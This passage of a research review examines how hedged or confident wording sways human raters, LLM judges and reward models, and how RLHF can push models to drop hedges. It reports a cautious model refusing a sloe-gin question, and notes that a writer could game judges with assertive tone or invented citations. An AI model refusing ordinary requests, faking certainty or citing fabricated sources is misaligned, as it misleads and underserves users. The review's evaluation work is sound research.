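The hidden instructions give somewhat better evidence about cause. On average, texts written under the cautious instruction got the lowest quality ratings, and the assertive instruction raised ratings slightly. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of responses that refused the request from 3.5% to 24%. When asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater who marked that answer down was penalising it for being unhelpful,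 whatever they thought of its tone.

### Who relies on a hedged answer

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) measured reliance with a trivia game like the one Rathi and colleagues later used in several languages. An AI called Marvin answered questions about the capitals of little-known countries, and the 25 American participants saw only the beginning of each answer. They relied on confidently worded answers 89% of the time, plain answers 86%, and hedged answers 9.5%.

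The low figure for hedged answers comes mostly from phrases that express strong doubt. Zhou and colleagues put phrases of intermediate certainty in a separate group, and people relied on many of those far more often:

| Beginning of the answer | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
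| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

Each participant accounts for four percentage points here, so small differences mean little. The results do not show that every hedge makes people abandon an answer.

Players in this game could look up the answer without penalty, so it made sense to do so after reading "I'm not sure". Their low reliance on hedged answers therefore doesn't show a bias against hedging. Their reliance on plain answers is more worrying. When Zhou and colleagues put ordinary multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, only about 5% of the answers contained an epistemic marker. The models often got such questions wrong, but people treated plain answers almost as if they were guaranteed to be correct. That fits van Elswyk's view that a plain statement signals knowledge by default.

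In a second set of experiments, participants saw Marvin's full answers over 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for looking the answer up. In one version, Marvin always boosted correct answers and hedged wrong ones. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the boosted answers and about 1% of the hedged ones.

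In another version, Marvin boosted five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants relied on 81% of the boosted answers in those rounds, although only 66% were correct. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but it was reasonable given the scoring. Relying on an answer with a two-thirds chance of being right earned a third of a point on average, while looking it up earned nothing, so participants who couldn't tell which boosted answers were wrong should have relied on all of them.

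The false confidence continued to hurt participants' choices after it ended. In the last 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording matched its accuracy again, these participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which had seen Marvin hedge five correct answers early on, made the right choice 98% of the time in the same rounds. People seem to recover more easily from an assistant's underconfident wording than from its overconfident wording. However, each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying.

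### A taste for certainty or a dislike of doubt

Scorers may prefer a boosted text to a hedged one because they like certainty or because they dislike doubt. If they like certainty, they should also score the boosted text above a plain one. If they dislike doubt, they should score the plain text above the hedged one, but adding "undoubtedly" to the plain text should raise its score little. A comparison needs a plain version to show which reason applies.

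In the trivia game, boosters raised reliance by only 3 points above plain answers, while hedges lowered it by 77. Much of that gap comes from the strength of the hedges, and boosters had little room to raise reliance above 86%.

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four public preference datasets that developers had used to train a reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The researchers conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty.

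The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since boosters gave texts no advantage, but the second half is less secure. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones, and plain texts 9% more often than boosted ones. By that measure, boosters did about as badly as hedges. Only the comparison of hedged with boosted texts, in which annotators chose the hedged ones 8% less often, suggests that they particularly disliked doubt.

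Hedged texts may also have lost because they were worse. In the researchers' tests of 2023 models on four-option questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and boosted answers 53%. An annotator who judged only accuracy would therefore reject hedged answers more often. To show a bias against hedging, a study would have to compare equally accurate answers.

The reward model trained on these collections gave much clearer results. Zhou and colleagues used it to score different ways of beginning an answer to "What is the capital of...?" Plain beginnings scored highest, with an average of 4.03, followed by boosted ones at 0.82 and hedged ones at −1.86.

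Those gaps are enormous on the scale that reward models normally use. Under the standard formula, they predict how often a person would prefer one text to another:

- plain over hedged: 1 / (1 + e^−5.89) ≈ 99.7%
- plain over boosted: 1 / (1 + e^−3.21) ≈ 96%
- boosted over hedged: 1 / (1 + e^−2.68) ≈ 94%

The annotators' choices were much closer to even. The reward model may have exaggerated a weak pattern in its training data. But the test answers also stopped before naming a capital, and a reward model trained on complete texts may score fragments unreliably. A fairer test would score complete answers that differ only in their markers of confidence or uncertainty.

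These results are better evidence that raters dislike doubt than that they like certainty. Similarly, Macharla Vasu and colleagues found that adding hedges affected their model reviewers more than removing boosters did. With such scorers, a writer would gain more by deleting hedges like "probably" than by adding boosters like "undoubtedly".

### Longer explanations and well-placed hedges

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the wording and length of explanations affect people's confidence in a model's answers. In the main experiment, 179 participants estimated the chance that a model's answers to exam and trivia questions were correct. The models wrote explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave no reasons.

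More confident wording and longer explanations both made people more confident in the answer. But longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. One measure of this is how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. Participants scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

The models sometimes changed their reasons to suit the tone, so the versions differed in more than stated confidence. In one physics question, the correct answer was that two carts stuck together have the same velocity. The "not sure" version wrongly suggested that they might be moving in different directions. A participant who lost confidence after reading that may have been responding to the bad argument as much as to the hedge.

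To see what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most people knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

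Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show how much depends on where the hedges go. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person described a piece and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 tried to place it. The model was right only 36% of the time in the recordings they chose. In the study, 210 people in the UK took the position of the person giving instructions and said whether they would accept each move. Most of them couldn't see the board and had to judge from the model's message:

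| Message from the model | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and hedges on about half the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and hedges where the model reported high uncertainty | 60% | 50% |

For the third version, the researchers used the correct answers to decide where to put the hedges. Acceptance of the wrong moves they hedged fell from 59% with a description alone to 34%. Acceptance of correct moves, which carried no hedges, fell by about 5 points, which was not significant. So well-placed hedges can greatly reduce reliance on errors without much reducing acceptance of correct moves.

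The fourth version is more realistic because it doesn't require knowing which moves are wrong. The researchers added a hedge whenever the model's reported uncertainty passed a threshold, which put hedges on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. People evidently followed the hedges even on the correct moves, where acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, although 13 moves are too few for a precise estimate.

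The two studies' results probably differ because the models' confidence predicted correctness better in one than in the other. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the internal confidence of the models used by Steyvers and colleagues scored 0.75 to 0.78, while GPT-4.1's reported confidence scored 0.5 on the moves in the puzzle study. About 69% of GPT-4.1's hedges fell on wrong moves, but about 64% of all its moves were wrong, so hedging at random would have worked almost as well.

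These participants were deciding whether to accept a move, not rating the message. A rater who saw the same messages without the board might score every hedged message lower, including those whose hedges would have prevented a mistake. To reward well-placed hedges, developers would need to check the ratings against whether each move was correct.

### Persuasion by confident models

Persuasion is a harder test than reliance on trivia answers, because people may already have a view. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader argued for the right or wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders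 earned money when they succeeded.

In 67.5% of cases, quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. The gap was larger when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, with 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, while those Claude tried to mislead got 55% right.

To find out why, the researchers counted words in the chats. Claude used hedges less often than people did and used extreme boosters, such as "absolutely" and "completely", more often. Persuaders who used these boosters more often were more successful, and Claude's greater use of them could account for about 1.5 points of its nearly 8-point lead. The frequency of hedges did not predict success. Unlike the ratings and reliance results, this suggests that people were responding more to a liking for certainty than to a dislike of doubt.

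This analysis is weaker evidence, though, because nobody assigned the hedges and boosters at random. Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for people, and its boosters may have come with better explanations. The analysis used totals for the whole quiz, so it could easily miss a hedge that caused a loss on a single question. The researchers describe it as exploratory and warn that a word count doesn't account for context.

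A second experiment suggests that expressing confidence isn't enough to make a model more persuasive than people. The model DeepSeek v3 used extreme boosters even more often than Claude, but quiz takers followed it 62.6% of the time, not significantly more than the 59.3% of the time they followed people on the same types of question. Models don't generally persuade better than people either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

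Claude's advantage over human persuaders also faded during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point with each question. Most of the decline came when Claude argued for wrong answers, much as confident witnesses lost credibility after a mistake. After a quiz taker had firmly resisted one of Claude's false arguments, its later success rate fell from 73% to 60%, while human persuaders had no such drop. People who reject one argument may be harder to persuade in general, which may explain some of the drop. People who rate single answers from an unfamiliar model are in the same position as a quiz taker at the first question, when Claude's advantage was largest.

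## Tests of language-model judges with hedged and assertive answers

Researchers test language-model judges by taking answers whose quality they already know, adding or removing epistemic markers such as hedges while keeping the content fixed, and counting how often the verdict changes. They can show the same model both versions because, unlike a human rater, it won't remember the first version in a fresh session.

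### Counting changed verdicts

Researchers have introduced two rates for this purpose:

- verdict switch rate = all changed verdicts / all verdicts
- bias sensitivity rate = right verdicts that became wrong / verdicts that were right at first

Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers. After researchers add a hedge to each answer, the judge rejects 18 of those 90 but accepts 3 of the other 10. The verdict switch rate is 21% (21 of 100), and the bias sensitivity rate is 20% (18 of 90). Acceptance falls by 15 percentage points, from 90% to 75%.

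The switch rate doesn't show which way the verdicts moved, so readers also need the change in acceptance. The bias sensitivity rate doesn't count the three verdicts that improved. Neither rate subtracts the verdicts that would have changed if the judge had read the same answer twice, so a low rate may be only noise.

### EMBER and the judges of 2024

EMBER, the first benchmark for this problem, comes from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024). Its larger part has 2,000 answers to trivia and search questions. GPT-4o inserted common hedges or boosters into each answer, and people checked the results. The judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and said whether the graded answer was correct. These are the results for answers that GPT-4 had written:

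| Judge | Correct answers accepted (plain, boosted, hedged) | Wrong answers accepted (plain, boosted, hedged) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0%, 90.1%, 47.8% | 53.2%, 38.4%, 12.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8%, 94.4%, 91.8% | 32.1%, 26.3%, 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6%, 77.9%, 77.4% | 14.7%, 8.9%, 10.2% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7%, 91.2%, 73.7% | 17.9%, 16.7%, 11.4% |

Hedges made all four judges less likely to accept both correct and wrong answers. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell by 19 points for correct answers and 6.5 points for wrong ones. Boosters also lowered acceptance, though usually by less. The judges had the reference answer, so they did not need the writer's confidence as a clue.

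A fifth judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also seems to have accepted correct answers less often when they were hedged. Combining the appendix's results for the two sets of questions shows a fall from 91.7% to 88.5%. The main results present this judge as an exception that accepted correct answers more often when they were hedged, but they appear to have swapped its figures for correct and wrong answers.

Hedging and boosting barely changed the accuracy of human graders who had the same reference answers. Nine people, in three groups, each graded 100 answers in one of the three versions. They correctly graded 87.3% of the plain answers, 87.3% of the boosted ones and 87.0% of the hedged ones. Over all 2,000 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 90% to 80% when the answers were hedged. The human sample is small, but a drop as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown. These graders may have done better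 than the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues because the crowdworkers had no reference answers.

EMBER's hedges were mostly strong. The list of 20 includes "I'm not sure" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer" but not "probably" or "I think". About one in seven of the inserted hedges was "seems unlikely", "I don't know" or "not be entirely accurate". These nearly retract the answer, so rejecting answers that contain them is somewhat justified. Even if GPT-4o rejected every such answer, that would explain only about 13 of the 19 points.

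In the other part of EMBER, judges chose between a right and a wrong response to the same instruction. GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time when both were plain, 88.3% when only the right one was hedged, and 96.2% when only the wrong one was hedged. When the right response was hedged and the wrong one was boosted, accuracy was 90.3%, slightly higher than when the wrong one was plain. GPT-4o seems to have penalized hedging without rewarding expressions of certainty, much like the annotators whose choices trained reward models.

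### Stronger judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, introduced JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases and 18 judges. Its test of assertiveness has 351 pairs of responses that people had already compared. A language model made the worse response more assertive and removed assertive wording from the better one. A second model then checked that the better response was still better. The table gives results for six of the judges:

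| Judge | Accuracy on the original pairs | Right verdicts reversed by the rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.2% | 5.9% |
| o4-mini | 88.6% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.5% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.5% | 35.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 80.1% | 43.8% |
| Prometheus-7B | 64.1% | 68.4% |

Prometheus-7B reversed 68.4% of its right verdicts. Choosing at random would reverse only half, so noise alone can't explain the result. Developers had fine-tuned both Prometheus and Selene to evaluate text. Selene was more accurate than Qwen3-8B on the original pairs but reversed its right verdicts more than twice as often, so a developer who compared the two only on accuracy would have picked the one that was easier to mislead.

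Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave newer judges a similar test. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had a language model reword the false answer to each to sound assertive ("It is definitively established that...") and the correct answer to sound hedged ("It is possible that..."). Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 26B and gpt-oss-120b, did so 92.8% and 92.4% of the time. The scores cover only reworded answers, so some of the errors may come from the judges not knowing the answer rather than from the tone.

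Stronger judges do seem less affected by tone on questions like these, but the improvement is smaller than the difference between that 99% and the 73.7% GPT-4o got when it graded hedged answers one at a time. The closest match in EMBER is the choice between a hedged right response and a boosted wrong one, where GPT-4o already scored 90.3%. The two tests also use different questions.

### Warnings, self-critique and retraining

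Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that need no training. In bias-aware prompting, the instructions warn the judge about the bias before it sees the answers. In self-debiasing, the judge first gives a verdict, then examines whether the bias influenced that verdict, and then decides again. They also tested an external critic, a separate model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect four other biases. The table shows how many of the 500 confidence questions each judge got wrong:

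| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 5 | 38 | 36 |
| Warning | 5 | 20 | 18 |
| Self-critique | 3 | 19 | 19 |
| External critic | 5 | 43 | 42 |

The warning and the self-critique each cut the two smaller judges' errors by about half, while the external critic added a few errors. Claude made too few errors to show much improvement.

However, the hedged answer is always right in this test, so a judge that always picked the less confident answer would score 100%. A warning about assertive answers could push a judge some way towards that rule. Detecting this overcorrection would require half the questions to pair a correct assertive answer with an incorrect hedged one.

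EMBER's pairs do include that arrangement, and its results for remedies are less encouraging. When Llama-3-70B compared pairs, warning it that "the epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" reduced the penalty for hedging the right response only from 16.5 points to 14.2. Having it reason step by step before answering reduced the penalty to 7.7 points. But when it graded single answers, the penalty for hedging a correct one rose from 3.0 points to 4.3 with the warning and to 13.6 with the reasoning. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* concludes that both methods improve robustness, but the single-answer results contradict this.

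A developer can also retrain the judge. Zhou, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o write responses with subtle errors and a prominent biasing feature, such as an assertive tone. They then trained judges to prefer the better response. Across all 12 biases, the training cut the bias sensitivity rate of one judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, from 26.9% to 10.8%. The same training without the biased examples lowered it only to 20.7%.

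This judge also shows signs of overcorrection. After retraining, it was right on 72.1% of the original pairs and 77.4% of the pairs in which the biasing features favoured the wrong choice. A judge that ignored those features would be about equally accurate on both sets. This one seems to have learned to count them against a response, though the rewording may also have made some of the worse responses easier to spot. The figures combine all the biases, so they don't show how much of this involves assertiveness. A judge that marked down every firm statement would also be unfair to writers whose evidence justified firmness.

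### Judging without an answer key

A judge that knows the answer to a trivia question can ignore whether a response sounds hedged or assertive. When the argument is about whether a proposed bypass will cut traffic, nobody can look up the answer, so the judge has to weigh the reasons, and a slight preference for either tone can change the result.

Under the formula for reward models, a hedge matters more when the two answers' scores are close. Suppose a hedge lowers an answer's score by 0.4 points. If the correct answer would otherwise lead by 5 points, hedging it lowers its chance of winning from 99.3% to 99.0%. If the two answers would otherwise score the same, the same hedge lowers that chance from 50% to 40%. A judge could therefore score 99% on the test by Yin and colleagues and still penalise hedges noticeably when the scores are close.

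In EMBER, Llama-3-70B compared responses from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in cases where both, one or neither might be right. It preferred GPT-4o's responses 58.6% of the time when they were plain, and 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them. This 36-point drop is more than twice the 16.5-point drop when one response was right and the other wrong. On the formula's scale, the penalty that caused the 16.5-point drop would lower 58.6% to about 32%, so the judge's more even initial preference can account for most of the difference between the two drops.

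Macharla Vasu and colleagues came closest to testing open-ended proposals. They rewrote research papers, and all six model reviewers favoured the confident versions. Rewriting alone doesn't explain this, because versions with features of native or non-native English made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, preferred the native version 19% of the time and the non-native version 21%.

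All six models also rated the hedged versions below the original papers, while only two rated the confident versions significantly above them. Again, the effect seems to be mostly a penalty for doubt, though the hedged versions contained unusually many hedges.

Comparing a judge's scores with people's may not reveal a bias toward confident writing. Sonnet's scores for the original papers matched human reviewers' scores slightly better than the reviewers' scores matched one another (0.88 against 0.84). Reading the judge's reasons may not reveal the bias either. The models' reviews of confident versions were more favorable about presentation, which could be fair, but also about methodology and theory, which were meant to be the same in both versions.

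A judge without an answer key may have to accept an argument's evidence without checking it. Yin and colleagues ran another test in which the false answer cited invented studies and institutions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer only 78.8% of the time, and Gemma 4 only 51.0%. The warning raised Claude's score to 90.6%, and self-critique raised it to 84.4%. Claude's critiques typically identified the citation as fabricated and the claim as false, but still described the verdict as unbiased. A writer who wants to seem certain may therefore gain more from inventing a source than from assertive wording.

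When no answer is objectively right, judges can also differ in how much weight they give to caution. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate qualities, including explicit uncertainty. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the separate comparisons analysed, so they often identified the same differences but weighted them differently.

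Cao and colleagues estimated those weights with a formula much like the one for reward models:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + ...))

Each *d* records which response has more of a quality, each *w* is the weight of that quality, and *b* allows for a general leaning towards A. Replacing the judges' own weights with weights fitted to a chosen set of reference labels raised average agreement with the labels from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

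A developer could use this method to find a judge's weight on uncertainty and change it. But if the people who supplied the labels disliked hedges, the new weights would penalize hedges too. Neither a single weight on uncertainty nor a count of hedges can reward calibration. The judge would need to assess a separate quality, such as how well the stated confidence fits the evidence.

No published test appears to have changed only the hedges in a political argument or a forecast and then asked a language model to judge it. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) has a framework that would suit such a test. Two advocates argue for opposite conclusions on a legal question, and the experiment measures how much an advocate's quality affects the model judge's decision. It also examines what legal content and rhetorical form each contribute. Rhetorical form covers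 much more than confidence, but an experimenter could isolate confidence by keeping both advocates' arguments fixed and hedging only one side. With forecasts, the experimenter could also wait for the outcome and calculate how much a preference for confident forecasts had reduced the judge's accuracy.

### Models that debate each other

Models also judge arguments when they debate one another, since each has to decide whether to change its answer. *CRAwDAD* (Vamosi and Forkert, 2026) tested two open models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, on 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model gave an answer, its reasons and a confidence level. The other could agree or criticise the answer, and if they disagreed, the debate could run up to four turns in all.

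Both models changed their answers more often when the opponent was more confident. Vamosi and Forkert note that it is unclear whether the models responded to the stated confidence or to better arguments. The models were less confident on harder questions, so a confident opponent may often have had an easy case to make. But they were generally about as confident in their wrong first answers as in their right ones, so confidence seems a poor guide to who was right. The prompt had also told the first speaker to be more self-confident.

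Debate still improved accuracy, from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3. In 577 cases, it corrected a wrong answer that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. So any influence confidence had was too weak to stop the reasons from mattering.

Confidence also tended to grow during the debates. A model that switched to its opponent's answer often became more confident in it than it had been in its own, while a model that kept its answer did not become less confident. Scoring a debate by final confidence would therefore partly measure how much the models had agreed.

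Other debate systems deliberately take confidence into account. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) prompts debaters to pay special attention to one another's confidence scores as signs of reliability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called ReConcile, which weights each model's vote according to its confidence and shows the reasoning of confident models to those that disagree.

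Systems that weight votes by stated confidence depend on calibration. For example, three models might answer a question with several possible answers, two choosing the same one with 45% confidence each and the third choosing another with 95%. If the weights equal the stated confidence, the third model wins by 0.95 to 0.90. But if that model is right only 60% of the time when it claims 95%, its vote should count for 0.60, and the other two should win. ReConcile adjusts the stated figures for this reason. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) instead trains the models, first to state confidence that matches how often they are right, and then to use the confidence that others state.

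To test whether stated confidence persuades a model, an experimenter could save the critiques from debates like Vamosi and Forkert's, change only the stated confidence, and have the other model respond again. If the critiques changed more answers at 95% confidence than at 65%, the stated confidence must have caused the difference, because the arguments would be the same.

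## What training on ratings does to stated confidence

A judge that scores hedged text slightly lower does limited harm when people use it only to compare finished texts. It can do far more harm when people use its scores to train a writer, because the training affects everything the writer produces afterwards.

### How a 55% preference becomes an 8% hedging rate

Suppose raters compare pairs of equally correct answers, one plain and one hedged, and pick the plain one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices exactly under the standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the plain version a lead of

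ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Developers then train the writer on the reward model's scores. They usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, since otherwise the writer may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Training therefore tries to maximise

average reward − β × departure

Here β is the penalty weight. The departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original's. If the writer's only choice is whether to hedge, the best trade-off is

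new odds of hedging = old odds × e^(−0.20/β)

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of hedging fall by a factor of e^2, or about 7.4. For a writer that used to hedge 40% of the time, the odds fall from 0.67 to 0.09, so it now hedges about 8% of the time.

The division by β does the damage. The lead of 0.20 is the logarithm of the raters' odds, which were 1.22 to 1, so dividing it by 0.1 raises those odds to the tenth power. The table shows where a 40% hedging rate ends up under other assumptions:

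| Raters who pick the plain version | Penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.1 | Penalty weight 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 39% | 31% | 23% |
| 55% | 35% | 8% | 1% |
| 60% | 31% | 1% | 0.02% |

These values are illustrative, but the weights are realistic. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) used 0.1, and *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 0.01 for one model and 0.05 for another. But a weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards. Developers also often stop training long before the writer reaches the best trade-off, so the table shows only the direction of training.

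Hedging less also makes a writer's unhedged statements less reliable. Suppose a writer gets half its answers right, and hedges 65% of its wrong answers and 15% of its right ones. Before training, 71% of its unhedged answers are right. If training divides the odds of hedging by 7.4 in both groups, the writer hedges 20% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, and the share of unhedged answers that are right falls to 55%. The writer still gets half its answers right, but readers have a harder time telling which ones to check.

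### Reward models that prefer plain errors

The calculation assumes that a reward model has learned to score hedged answers lower. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Bias After Another* with five publicly available reward models, including the one that led a major leaderboard at the time. They took questions from four collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and wrote each answer in two versions, a plain one beginning "The answer is" and a hedged one beginning "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

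With right and wrong answers, that makes four types. Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should rank them in this order:

1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

A right answer should always score higher than a wrong one, whatever the wording. Hedging should lower the score of a right answer, because it makes a useful answer less definite, and raise the score of a wrong answer, because it warns the reader.

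All five models generally scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, reversing the correct order at the bottom of the ranking. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the leaderboard's top model scored the hedged error higher only 2.4% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question collection was a model from the research institute AllenAI, which scored hedged errors higher 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions.

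Hedging the right answer also made the models worse at picking it. Averaged over the four collections, they chose the right answer over a plain wrong one this often:

| Reward model | Right answer plain | Right answer hedged | Right answer hedged, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
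| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 49% |

The average drop was 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing. The 2023 DeBERTa model dropped least, but its score was already at chance level.

The most relevant comparison for training is between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answer, because a writer can always drop a hedge without changing anything else. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the unhedged version of a right answer higher 99.7% of the time when it could identify the answer as right, and 98.6% of the time when it couldn't. A writer trained on such scores would have no incentive to hedge any answer.

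Fein and colleagues did not train any writers, so their results show what these reward models score highly, not what a writer would learn from those scores. They also used a fairly strong hedge, and a milder one such as "probably" might have lowered the score less.

### Why JudgeBiasBench found less bias

JudgeBiasBench, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues that makes the worse of two responses sound more assertive, includes three of the same reward models, and two of them did well on it. The table compares the share of right verdicts that each model lost in the two studies. The figures for Fein and colleagues are minimums, worked out from the fall in accuracy:

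| Reward model | Right answer hedged (Fein and colleagues) | Worse answer made assertive (JudgeBiasBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | at least 37% | 6.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | at least 30% | 7.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | at least 30% | 20.7% |

Several differences in design probably contribute. JudgeBiasBench uses full responses to users' requests, in which a change of tone affects a small part of the text, while the hedge used by Fein and colleagues was longer than many of the answers. JudgeBiasBench also weakened assertive wording in the better response without necessarily adding an admission of doubt, which earlier results suggest scorers mark down most. Finally, JudgeBiasBench discarded any reworded pair in which a strong model no longer picked the better response. This was meant to remove pairs whose quality had really changed, but it probably also removed some pairs whose responses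 were close in quality, where a change of tone matters most.

Counting reversed verdicts can also miss a bias that matters for training. Across all the biases tested on reward models, the rewording cut the better response's average lead from 9.15 to 8.54 points with Skywork-Llama-8B, and from 1.44 to 0.92 with AllenAI's model. The drops are similar, but Skywork's lead was so large that few verdicts changed. That lead doesn't offset the bias in training, where the scores compare a model's own drafts, which may differ only in style. Even a score 0.3 points lower for one style, half of Skywork's drop, would cut the odds of the model using that style by a factor of 20 at a penalty weight of 0.1.

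Data curation still seems to help. Zhou and colleagues credit the newer Skywork models' robustness to larger and more carefully filtered sets of human preferences. In the assertiveness test, an older Skywork model reversed 21.6% of its correct verdicts, compared with 6.3% for a newer one of the same size, also based on Llama 3.1. But the newer models did badly with Fein and colleagues' hedges, so filtering that makes a reward model more robust to an assertive tone doesn't necessarily stop it from penalising admissions of doubt.

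### Removing the hedging direction

Fein and colleagues' repair works inside the reward model. Before it gives a text a score, a reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers fed each model hedged and plain versions of the same answers, averaged the points for each group, and drew a line from one average to the other. That line is the "hedging" direction. They then removed it from every new text's point:

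new point = old point − α × (amount along the direction) × direction

In two dimensions, if the hedging direction is the horizontal axis, full removal (α = 1) moves a text from (3, 4) to (0, 4). Whatever the vertical axis represents, such as the quality of the answer, stays the same. The method doesn't require retraining and needed only 500 to about 1,200 examples from each collection.

The repair almost eliminated the penalty for hedging a right answer (see the table of accuracies), while average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. It also seemed to work on texts unlike the examples. In 257 cases where the repair changed which response a model preferred on that general test, GPT-5.1 gave the newly preferred response an average uncertainty rating of 3.3 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.4 for the response preferred before.

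After the repair, the models' preferences also depended more on whether they could identify the right answer. On MMLU, the repaired Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the plain version of a right answer 65% of the time when it could identify the answer as right, and 34% of the time when it couldn't.

Removing too much can destroy useful information, however. In another test, the researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer and measured the correlation between the level a model preferred and whether it could identify the right answer. Fully removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Half-strength removal left the Llama model's correlation unchanged. That model's preference for high confidence had evidently carried some information about which answers were right.

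Even a reward model that ranked all four types correctly wouldn't necessarily teach a writer to hedge at the right times, because the size of the gaps matters as well as their order. Suppose hedging a right answer costs *a* points and hedging a wrong one gains *b*. A writer whose answer has a chance *p* of being right does better by hedging only if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *a*

If the two gaps are equal, hedging raises the expected rating only when the answer is more likely wrong than right. For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, like the one about the bypass, "probably" raises the expected rating only if *b* is more than 2.3 times *a*.

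### Training with stated confidence scores

Leng and colleagues found a similar bias in 2024, with numbers instead of words. They added a random confidence score to the end of existing responses, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), and asked reward models to compare the two versions. All the reward models they tested tended to favour the version with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. The bias was weaker when the prompt did not explain the confidence scale.

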